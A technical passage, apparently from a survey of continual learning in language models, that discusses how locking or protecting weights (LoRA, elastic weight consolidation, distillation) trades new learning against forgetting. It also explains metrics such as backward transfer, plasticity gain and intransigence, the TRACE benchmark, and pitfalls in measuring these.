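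High accuracy of this kind does little to show whether a model could learn a task that requires new features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* that the model's features have no plasticity once SEQ\* and KLDA have locked it. They also measured, without using an output layer, how much training on a new task improved the separation between its classes in the features. On Banking77, separation improved by 2.7 points with LoRA and 6.1 with full fine-tuning. They also found that retraining only the output layer can restore much of the accuracy lost on old tasks, so a classifier's scores depend heavily on how its output layer uses the features.

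### What free-form text requires

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If $h_t$ is the list of features at position $t$ and $U$ is the output matrix, then

$$P(w_{t+1}=w\mid w_1,\dots,w_t) = \frac{e^{u_w\cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h_t}},$$

where $u_w$ is the row of $U$ for token $w$. A trainer could lock the weights that compute $h_t$ and train only $U$, as SEQ\* does with its output rows. But every position in every text shares $U$. Changing a row to make a token more likely in one context also changes its probability in any other context with similar features. If the two contexts call for different tokens but have nearly the same features, no choice of $U$ can serve both well.

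Errors can also accumulate over a long answer. If a program has 200 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole program is right only 13% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it is right 82% of the time. A loss of plasticity that slightly lowers accuracy at each token could therefore greatly reduce the number of working programs.

A long answer, such as a program, may not require large changes to the weights. A pretrained model may already predict most of the program's tokens well, leaving only a few for training to correct. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers. The smaller change would harm learning only if the task needed the larger one.

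### Locking and new facts

Facts are a clearer test, because a model can't produce an arbitrary fact it has never learned just by reading its features differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 1.5B many questions, each 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. They treated a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in.

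Accuracy on the known facts in the training set showed whether the model had learned the format of the task. Accuracy on the unknown facts showed how many new facts it had learned. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set showed how much old knowledge it had kept.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training with different parts of the model unlocked. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's features separately. The attention part has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output.

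| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.6% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Key | 0.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Value | 0.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Output | 0.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| All attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, last matrix | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, first two matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
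| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Locking the feed-forward layers and training only attention cut the share of new facts learned from 94.6% to 1.0%. The model still learned the format, and answered 94.6% of the known training facts correctly, compared with 99.0% under full training. But the format was easy to learn, because the model could already answer these questions when its prompt contained a few examples.

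The model forgot the most where it learned the most new facts. Kaplan and colleagues call this relationship monotonic, but in their figures, training the last feed-forward matrix taught the model more new facts than training the query matrices did and also preserved more old ones. They also claim in an appendix that training the whole attention part is not enough to limit forgetting, which conflicts with the 93.1% in the table.

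New facts do not always cause forgetting, either. In another experiment, the model learned the countries of a million invented places. Accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points when the names combined pieces of real ones, as in "Bergadena", but by only about 4 points when the names were random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links the features of a name, $k$, to an answer. A training step on a new fact then shifts the scores of an old fact's possible answers in proportion to $k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}$, so names with similar features interfere with each other much more than names with nearly orthogonal features.

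With all its original weights locked, the model still learned about 95% of the new facts when LoRA added trainable weights to every layer. This was true at both rank 16 and rank 64, which kept 81.4% and 83.4% of the old facts respectively. Rank-16 LoRA has far fewer trainable weights than the attention layers, so the number of trainable weights does not explain why training attention alone failed. Access to the feed-forward layers seems to matter more. Attention may also learn facts slowly. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and a higher rate or longer training might have taught it more.

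In the same setting, elastic weight consolidation over-protected old knowledge when its penalty was too strong. At a moderate strength, the model learned 94.8% of the new facts and kept 82.6% of the old ones. At a much higher strength, it kept 86.9% of the old facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones, about 50 points below full training, a gap called intransigence. A distillation penalty gave a much better combination of learning and retention.

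### LoRA on code, mathematics and long documents

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning extend the evidence to longer answers. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, which compared the two methods on code and mathematics with Llama 2 7B. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining, which is further training on a large body of text. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weights had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA matrix.

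More recent experiments suggest that the gap depends on how much the model has to learn relative to the size of the LoRA matrices. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. On typical datasets for instruction following and step-by-step reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Its loss continued to fall, but more slowly, so in these runs the low rank made learning less efficient without stopping it.

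LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone, even when each had about 250 million trainable weights. Using LoRA on both did no better than using it on the feed-forward layers alone. These results agree with the experiment on facts, although the datasets here consisted mainly of long answers.

Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, found a similar capacity limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. Each example had about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. Those examples contain about 30 million output tokens, so a fairly low rank can be enough to learn a large amount of long-form text if the format and subject are consistent.

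Some of the remaining gaps may come from the training settings. *LoFT*, by Tastan and colleagues, substantially narrowed the gap by making the optimiser handle LoRA's low-rank updates more like those of full fine-tuning. In a classification experiment by Alderete and colleagues, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.1 points at conventional learning rates, but LoRA led by 0.4 points when the same search chose each method's rate. Gaps on code measured at a single learning rate therefore need the same caution as the earlier comparisons of forgetting.

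### Summaries and classification in one locked model

Few experiments compare generation and classification with the same weights locked. Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) come close in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*. They locked J1-Large, a model with 7 billion weights, and trained a small network with about 25 million trainable weights to produce 400 extra vectors that are placed before each input. They compared the result with T0++, a fully fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, on many kinds of task. Scores are out of 100.

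| Kind of task | Locked J1-Large | Fine-tuned T0++ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.9 | 84.6 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| Topic classification | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Sentence completion | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 33.7 | 36.0 |
| Questions without documents | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Answers taken from a passage | 26.0 | 28.5 |
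| Summarising | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| Text from structured data | 50.7 | 57.9 |

The locked model matched or beat T0++ on most fixed-answer tasks and trailed it on both summarising and writing text from structured data. That fits the argument that locking harms generation more. But T0++ was larger, had a different architecture and was pretrained on over three times as much text. Comparing the locked J1-Large with a fully fine-tuned copy of itself would remove those differences. The experiment also trained on all the tasks together and included no code, so it does not show how protecting weights affects code tasks that come late in a sequence.

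Levine and colleagues also provide evidence that locked models can generate good answers. They retrieved documents for each question, trained a separate 110-million-weight model to rank them, and gave the highest-ranked ones to a locked 17-billion-weight model. They also trained a prompt of vectors for the locked model. It matched the accepted answer on 51.6% of questions, compared with 51.4% for a much smaller, fully fine-tuned system that used the same retrieval method. With better retrieval, the locked model reached 53.7%, the same as a stronger fine-tuned system.

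The documents supplied much of the knowledge the locked model would otherwise have needed. The 7-billion-weight version scored 51.9% with the better retrieval system but only 21.6% with no documents. Its weights were locked in both cases, so the difference comes from the documents and does not measure how much locking hurt performance. The answers were also short, so the result does not show whether a locked model can learn to write long programs.

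### How scoring can mislead

The metric can distort comparisons like these. Exact-match scoring understates learning because it marks correct paraphrases as wrong. A score based on shared words can overstate learning, since a summary may match the reference's style and vocabulary but get a decision or a number wrong.

A model can have a low average loss even if it fails on a few important tokens. Suppose one model gives every correct token of a 200-token program a probability of 0.9. Another does the same except at two essential tokens, where it gives the correct choice a probability of 0.01. The second model would almost certainly get the program wrong, but its average loss is only modestly higher, at 0.150 compared with 0.105. Thinking Machines measured loss in its supervised experiments, so the equal losses it found may not mean that the models would be equally good at writing working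 code.

A preference score can also rise while a model forgets facts, so the score alone doesn't reveal the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions and answers. After full training, another language model preferred Qwen's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%, but Qwen's accuracy on facts it had known fell from 82.1% to 79.5%.

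### Separating length, knowledge and distance

A task such as programming can differ from classification in several ways at once. It may need longer answers, knowledge the model lacks, or behaviour far from what pretraining taught. To isolate one of these properties, a researcher can compare intransigence on two versions of a task that differ only in that property:

$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{with}}-P_{\text{with}})-(R_{\text{without}}-P_{\text{without}})$$

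Here $R$ is the unprotected reference model's score and $P$ is the protected model's score. Both models must start from the same weights, and each should use a learning rate that suits it. Subtracting the second gap removes any difficulty that protection causes on both versions.

Alderete and colleagues came close to this design for output length. They trained a 400-million-weight model to judge whether prompts were safe, and had it answer through a two-way output layer, a generated one-word verdict, or a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They expected LoRA to fall further behind full fine-tuning as the required output grew. Instead, it trailed by 2.8 points with the output layer, 2.7 with the one-word verdict, and not at all with the reason. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help LoRA, so the content of the reason made the difference. But they scored only the verdict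 and did not tune the learning rates for this model. Scoring the reasons would better test whether LoRA had learned to write them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a reward, is further evidence that length alone does not make a task harder to learn with locked weights. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning even at rank 1, although the answers could run to thousands of tokens. The company attributes this to the reward for a correct answer, which carries about one bit of information however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each would supply about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million trainable weights. Supervised training on long answers can teach far more per example, so researchers testing the effect of length need to keep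 the amount of new information constant.

The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of new knowledge, because it tested known and unknown facts with the same kinds of questions and short answers. Training only attention lowered the score by 4.4 points on the known facts and 93.6 points on the unknown ones. Part of that difference arises because the model had little left to learn about the known facts. A further check would be to give both the protected and the unprotected model the missing facts in the prompt. If most of the gap between them then disappeared, missing knowledge would be its main cause.

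Training only the attention weights on the Alpaca data raised the preference rate to 47.2% and achieved about 70% of the gain from full training. Much of this task was to follow instructions in a suitable style. The estimate is rough because it comes from 200 instructions, but locking the feed-forward layers did much less harm to this open-ended task than to learning short but unfamiliar facts.

Distance from pretraining is the hardest of the three to isolate. One measure is the model's loss on correct answers before fine-tuning. A researcher could set the same programming problems in a common language and a rare one, keep the programs similar in length, and include each language's rules in the prompt. If locking weights reduced learning more in the rare language, distance would be a likely cause, though the prompt might not supply all the knowledge the rare language requires. The formula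 from Larsen and colleagues gives a reason to expect this effect, since a model that starts further from a solution needs more free directions to reach it. The gap that Biderman and colleagues found in continued pretraining is weaker evidence, because training on a large body of text also gives the model more to learn.

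## Measuring retention and new learning

Measuring intransigence on a single new task requires only two scores, but a sequence of tasks requires more because the trainer must also track performance on each earlier task. The trainer can calculate nearly all the necessary measures from one table of scores if they decide what to record before training begins.

### Filling the score matrix

The trainer first chooses a fixed test set for every task in the sequence, old and new. These examples must not be used for training or for choosing settings such as the learning rate or how strongly to protect earlier learning. If the model also has to keep its general abilities, the trainer adds tests for those. The trainer then scores the model on every test set before training starts and again after training on each task. For eight tasks, this means nine rounds of testing and 72 task scores.

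*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) arranges such scores in a matrix. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $a_{0,j}$ be the starting model's score on task $j$. The invented example below has three tasks and two runs, one without protection and one with heavy protection.

| Model last trained on | Unprotected: task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Protected: task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
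|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the tasks | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Task 1 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 79 | 62 | 30 |
| Task 3 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 78 | 62 | 55 |

The trainer also needs a reference model for each task, with score $r_j$. In the example, the reference score is 80 on every task. Only then is there enough to compute four measures for a sequence of $T$ tasks:

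$$\text{final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

$$\text{plasticity gain} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(a_{j,j}-a_{j-1,j}\right), \qquad \text{intransigence on task } j = r_j-a_{j,j}$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in old tasks' scores from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. It is negative when the model forgets. Plasticity gain is a task's score after training on it minus its score just before. BWT leaves out the last task, because its score has had no time to change, and plasticity gain leaves out the first, because the model learns it before any protection applies.

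### Two runs with the same average

The next table shows the four measures for both runs and for a third run, in which the trainer locks every weight after the first task.

| Measure | Unprotected | Heavily protected | Everything locked after task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average | 65 | 65 | 46.7 |
| BWT | −22.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Plasticity gain | 50 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Average intransigence, tasks 2 and 3 | 0 | 21.5 | 50 |

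The first two runs finish level for opposite reasons. Without protection, the model learns every task to 80, then loses 30 points on the first and 15 on the second. The heavily protected model loses only two points, but it never gets beyond 62 and 55 on the later tasks. A short identity shows how the final average combines the two effects:

$$\text{final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

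For the unprotected run this is 80 − 15, and for the protected run about 65.7 − 0.7.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend preferring the model with higher BWT and forward transfer when two models have similar final averages. Forward transfer is the same in both runs here, so their rule picks the over-protected model. BWT alone is an even worse guide, because the model that learned nothing after the first task gets the best value of the three, as its scores on later tasks never rose and so could not fall. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting forgetting and intransigence together.

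*On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) examined image classifiers that learn new categories in stages. Most of the methods favoured stability so heavily that the model's features were no better after the last stage than after the first.

Plasticity gain detects the problem without a reference model, but it can understate how well a model has learned a task. If training on tasks 1 and 2 had already raised the score on task 3 to 60, training on task 3 could add only 20 points before reaching 80. The gain would be low even though the model had learned the task well, while intransigence would still be zero.

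Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting by subtracting the current score on a task from the model's best past score, whereas BWT uses the score just after training as the baseline. If a task's score is 70 just after training, then goes to 80, 60 and 50 as the model trains on later tasks, their measure gives 30 points of forgetting and BWT gives 20. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) reports relative forgetting, which divides each drop in score by the task's best past score. A fall from 80 to 60 and a fall from 40 to 30 then both count as 25%, which avoids penalising a model for having learned more in the first place.

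### Choosing a reference model

The meaning of intransigence depends on the reference model. *KeepLoRA* (2026) uses a model trained on the new task alone. This reference is easy to define and the trainer can reuse it for every method, but the gap between it and the protected model also includes other effects of the task sequence, such as loss of plasticity or help from earlier tasks. An unprotected model trained on the same sequence gives a gap closer to the effect of protection, although its weights still differ from the protected model's by the time the new task arrives. Using both references helps separate the effect of protection from the other effects of the sequence. If the unprotected model also does worse on the new task than the model trained on that task alone, protection cannot be the whole explanation.

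Chaudhry and colleagues instead use a model trained jointly on all the tasks so far as their reference. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, argue that joint training has an advantage that perfect stability and plasticity would not provide, because a model trained on all the data together can find features that work for all of it. They split image datasets at random into four equal parts and trained a network on one part after another, saving a copy after each. A linear classifier that used the features of all the saved copies could not lose anything to forgetting, but it still did worse than one that used a model trained on the accumulated data at each stage.

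Hess and colleagues showed the mechanism in a small experiment with handwritten digits. One task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the other was to tell small from large digits in noisy ones. They then tested whether networks could tell odd from even digits in noisy images. Training on both tasks jointly worked best, since the network could apply what it learned about noise to both distinctions.

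Joint training does not always give the higher reference score. In a small-data experiment with the TRACE benchmark, described below, models trained separately on each task averaged 57.6, while a jointly trained model averaged 52.3. A protected model that averaged 50 just after learning each task would have an intransigence of 7.6 relative to the single-task models and 2.3 relative to the jointly trained model.

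The formula for intransigence also varies. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* subtracts the model's overall accuracy at the end of the sequence from the joint model's, so the score includes forgetting as well as difficulty learning new tasks. If the joint model in the invented example averaged 80, both runs would have an intransigence of 15, although new learning was impaired in only one of them.

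Another approach is to train copies of the model on the same task at intervals. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and then discarded it. They measured the area under the copy's validation loss curve, which is smaller when the copy learns faster. They point out that comparing scores along the training sequence works only if the tasks are equally hard. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) also measures learning speed, using how quickly a model adapts to a task from a few examples.

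### The TRACE benchmark

TRACE is a widely used test of continual learning in language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it from eight tasks that they expected most models not to have trained on, with 5,000 training examples each. The table below lists the tasks in the standard order. The last two columns give scores for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights, just after it learned each task and after it had learned all eight.

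| Task | What the model does | Metric | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Judges the stance of Chinese social media posts | Accuracy | 50.0 → 45.4 | 51.1 → 27.7 |
| FOMC | Classifies statements on US monetary policy | Accuracy | 73.5 → 60.9 | 71.3 → 24.0 |
| MeetingBank | Summarises city council meetings | ROUGE-L | 52.3 → 45.7 | 51.0 → 12.1 |
| Py150 | Writes the next line of a Python program | Edit similarity | 58.0 → 51.2 | 57.8 → 0.4 |
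| ScienceQA | Answers school science questions | Accuracy | 76.4 → 63.7 | 68.0 → 0 |
| NumGLUE-cm | Solves arithmetic problems | Accuracy | 38.3 → 27.2 | 37.0 → 0 |
| NumGLUE-ds | Solves arithmetic problems | Accuracy | 58.2 → 54.8 | 48.6 → 0 |
| 20Minuten | Simplifies German news articles | SARI | 40.8 → 40.8 | 37.0 → 37.0 |
| Average | | | 55.9 → 48.7 | 52.7 → 12.7 |

Only MeetingBank, Py150 and 20Minuten are open-ended tasks. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text appears in the output in the same order. Edit similarity measures how few changes would turn one text into the other. SARI scores simplification based on which words the model kept, added and deleted.

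Wang and colleagues report BWT and the final average, which they call overall performance. (Their printed formula for BWT divides by the number of tasks, but their results fit division by one fewer, as in the definition above.) They concluded that full fine-tuning adapts to tasks better than LoRA because it scored 48.7 overall and LoRA scored 12.7. But the full matrices show that over four-fifths of this 36-point gap arose because LoRA forgot more of what it had learned. Just after learning each task, the LoRA model was only 3.2 points behind on average. It then lost about 40 points to forgetting, compared with 7 for full fine-tuning.

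This is the opposite of the usual finding, in which LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. The training settings may have contributed, since Wang and colleagues trained LoRA with a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning and made more passes over five of the eight datasets. The result also varied between models. With Baichuan 2 7B, LoRA scored 43.8 and full fine-tuning scored 43.4.

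TRACE has separate tests for abilities that the model had before the sequence began. They cover factual knowledge, school mathematics, general reasoning, questions in several languages, reading comprehension and common sense. For $M$ such tests, the general ability delta is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(G_{T,i}-G_{0,i}\right),$$

where $G_{0,i}$ is the score on test $i$ before the sequence and $G_{T,i}$ the score after it. Two similar measures cover following instructions and answering safely, with GPT-4 as the judge. After full fine-tuning on the sequence, GPT-4 rated the model's responses to instructions worse than the original model's 58% of the time and better only 12% of the time. On safety, most comparisons were ties.

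Scores on these tests can also reflect how a model has been trained to answer. Reasoning scores fell after most TRACE tasks but rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model on 500 examples per task, with worked reasoning added to the answers, it scored 12.7 points higher on school mathematics than after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the apparent loss in mathematics may therefore have come from training the model to answer with only a number.

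In the matrix for full fine-tuning, accuracy on FOMC was 65.8% after the fourth task, fell to 0% after ScienceQA, and recovered to 59.5% after the next task, which was arithmetic and contained nothing about monetary policy. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) saw the same kind of collapse and recovery with a newer Llama model in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, and set up a controlled version. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

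To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The copies scored nearly 100% at step 150 and 96% at the end of training. The retraining questions did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights.

### Scores from the output layer, a probe and the features

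A low score can mean that a model has lost a skill or that it has stopped using it, so it matters where in the model researchers measure. Kim and colleagues computed BWT and plasticity gain from three places in the same models.

- The trained output layer gives the model's own answers, which are what a user would see.
- A probe is a new linear classifier, trained on the model's features while the rest of the model stays locked. It measures how much a fresh output layer could recover.
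- The features can also yield a score without any trained classifier. A clustering algorithm sorts the test examples into groups by their features alone, and each group is then matched to the label that fits best. The score is high if examples with the same label end up together.

The models were four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which classify text, and six small generative models with 70 to 600 million weights. The tasks came in sequences of 5 to 15, and all involved classifying topics, user requests or relations between names in a sentence. The generative models wrote out the label as text. The methods ranged from no protection against forgetting to several kinds of replay and distillation. Most experiments used three random seeds.

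Backward transfer (BWT) differed depending on whether it was measured from the output layer, the features or the probe. For unprotected generative models, BWT from the output layer averaged −86.7, which is close to total forgetting. BWT from the probe was close to zero for most models and methods, and BWT from the features was in between. Pythia 410M, trained with a replay method on the user requests in CLINC150, answered 34% of the test examples correctly at the end of training, while clustering its features gave 71% of them the right label.

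Kim and colleagues then correlated BWT with plasticity gain across datasets and methods. A negative correlation means that runs that kept more of the old tasks tended to gain less on the new ones.

| Source of the scores | Configurations | Mean correlation | Range | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer | 10 models | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 | Mixed |
| Fresh probe | 10 models | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 | Mixed |
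| Features | 150 | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 | Negative in all 150 |

The sign of the correlation varied with the type of model. Measured from either the output layer or the probe, the correlation was positive for all four BERT and RoBERTa models and negative for all six generative models. The 150 configurations for the features combine these ten models with five clustering algorithms and three ways of scoring the clusters. They show that the result does not depend on the choice of algorithm, but they are not independent pieces of evidence because they reuse the same ten models.

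The formulas themselves also produce some negative correlation. BWT subtracts the score just after training, and plasticity gain adds it, so random variation in that score pushes the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose the scores before training, just after it and at the end vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. For a single task, the two measures then have covariance $-\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^2$ each, so their correlation is −0.5 even without a trade-off. The baseline for judging −0.74 is therefore closer to −0.5 than to zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the shared term and, because it affects all three sources, rely on the contrast between them.

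They also checked the result on 27 more combinations of model, dataset and method, using measures that need no clustering. One measure, which assigns each example to the label with the nearest average features, gave a correlation of −0.87. The contrast between sources was weaker when the BERT and RoBERTa models were given the task each example came from. All three sources then had negative correlations, from −0.46 to −0.63 for the output layer and from −0.78 to −0.91 for the features.

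The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning on the bank queries of Banking77 is the most useful one for judging over-protection. LoRA improved the features less, as described earlier, but retained more, with a feature BWT of −1.9 against −3.7 for full fine-tuning. The output layer showed little of this trade-off. Its plasticity gain was 87.5 points with LoRA and 95.8 with full fine-tuning, and its BWT was below −82 for both. Again, high scores on new labels were weak evidence of learning in the rest of the model.

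Finally, Kim and colleagues took three models that had finished their task sequences, locked everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer. The table averages the results over five benchmarks. Joint training on all the tasks scored 96.4%.

| Method during the sequence | Final average | After retuning the output layer | Share of the gap to joint training recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
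| No protection | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

Retuning recovered 96–99% of the gap with the last three methods, which all combine generated replay with distillation. Without protection, it recovered about three-quarters, and the remaining loss was uneven. On the relations benchmark FewRel, the retuned models were still about 44 points below joint training.

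These percentages are inflated because Kim and colleagues retuned the output layer on each task's own training data before testing that task, which steers the model towards the right set of labels. The jointly trained model had to choose among the labels of every task. Recovering accuracy after retuning also does not always prove retention. On TACRED, another benchmark of relations, unprotected Pythia 410M scored 98.9% after retuning, but its scores imply that retuning would have given about 88% just before the model trained on each task, so most of the final score did not depend on remembering the tasks.

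A more realistic version retuned the output layer once for all tasks, with roughly one stored example per label. On four combinations of dataset and method with Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the final average from 35.9% to 59.7% and backward transfer (BWT) from −69.7 to −17.1.

It is unknown how far these findings extend to open-ended tasks, which depend on the output layer at every token. The corresponding test would be to retune only the output layer of a model that had forgotten how to write code, then run the programs it writes.

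### Pitfalls

The measured gap between two methods can depend on which task comes last. In the LoRA run on TRACE, the average score was 34.0 after seven tasks and 12.7 after the eighth, German simplification (20Minuten). Full fine-tuning went from 46.3 to 48.7, so the gap between the methods grew from 12 points to 36 with the last task. The LoRA model scored zero on ScienceQA, below what guessing would give, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected format. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two task orders for TRACE, one ending with 20Minuten and the other with ScienceQA.

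Task order also affects whether a test can detect over-protection, because locked weights accumulate and later tasks suffer most. In the standard order, the open-ended tasks MeetingBank and Py150 come third and fourth, and the only open-ended task near the end is 20Minuten. Across five models, full fine-tuning raised the SARI score on 20Minuten by only 1 to 5 points over showing the untrained model six examples. A method could therefore fail to learn this task with almost no effect on its average score. Trainers who care about open-ended tasks should run at least one order that puts a more sensitive one last.

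Three runs give a very rough estimate. If intransigence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval from three runs is about 5 points either side of the mean. Trainers should compute any measure that uses the best past score within each run and then average the results, because averaging the scores first can understate forgetting. Suppose one run scores 80 and then 70 on a task, another scores 70 and then 80, and both end at 60. Forgetting is 20 points in each run, but averaging the scores first gives a peak of 75 and only 15 points of forgetting.

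The number of test questions also limits precision. *TRACE* describes 2,000 test examples per task, while *SAE-FD* (2026) lists 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points with 2,000 questions and 2.2 with 500. The NumGLUE-cm test may be far smaller, since nearly all its published scores are multiples of 1/81. If it has 81 questions, each answer changes the score by 1.2 points.

Exact-match scoring can make a change of format look like forgetting. According to *SAE-FD*, the official TRACE rules require an exact match on four of the classification and arithmetic tasks, and on ScienceQA they take the first character of the output as the answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 models fine-tuned to reason in Greek lost 3.0 points on common-sense questions, but the loss became a gain of 1.7 points when the same questions were asked in a constrained answer format.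 *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring the final answer and the required answer marker separately. Its method preserved the format better but did not consistently preserve correct answers.

**Measures with the same name.** *FreeMOCA* (2026) computes BWT by averaging the changes in old tasks' scores after every later task, not only at the end, which would give the unprotected run in the invented example a BWT of −18.3 instead of −22.5. Definitions of forward transfer differ even more. If an untrained network scored 25 on tasks 2 and 3 of that run, forward transfer would be 5 by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, 30 by *FreeMOCA*'s, and 50 by Kim and colleagues', who use the name for plasticity gain. Publishing the full score matrix lets readers compute whichever version they need.

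An average over tasks can hide a large loss on one task. With replay, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had the highest final average of its TRACE runs, 55.5, and a positive BWT of 2.6. Its general ability delta was only −2.3, although its score on school mathematics fell from 26.1% to 3.0%, because gains of 8 points in multilingual questions and 5 in reading comprehension offset much of that loss. Reporting the largest drop on any one task next to the mean would reveal such a loss, but a task's score can still hide losses on single questions.

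## Choosing which weights to protect

Scores on old and new tasks can reveal over-protection, but they don't identify the weights responsible. In the four-weight example, locking one weight harmed new learning more than locking the other three together. Most methods choose which weights to protect using an importance score, which estimates how much a task depends on a given weight. The trainer also has to choose whether to protect single weights, whole columns of a weight matrix, or features that many weights compute together.

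### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight move but ties it to its old value, as if by a spring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, the loss for the new task becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

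The strength $\lambda$ applies to all the springs, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each one. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines as an average over examples:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

A weight scores high if a small change to it would strongly affect the probability of the old task's correct answers. The score is the average of the squared gradients for individual examples. The gradients are squared before averaging because training on the old task ends where the gradients of different examples roughly cancel. Suppose raising one weight would increase the log-probability at a rate of 2 on half the examples and decrease it at the same rate on the other half, while for a second weight the rates are 0.1.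 Both average gradients are zero, but the average squares are 4 and 0.01, so the penalty for changing the first weight is 400 times as strong. Squaring the average gradient of a balanced batch instead would wrongly score both weights at zero.

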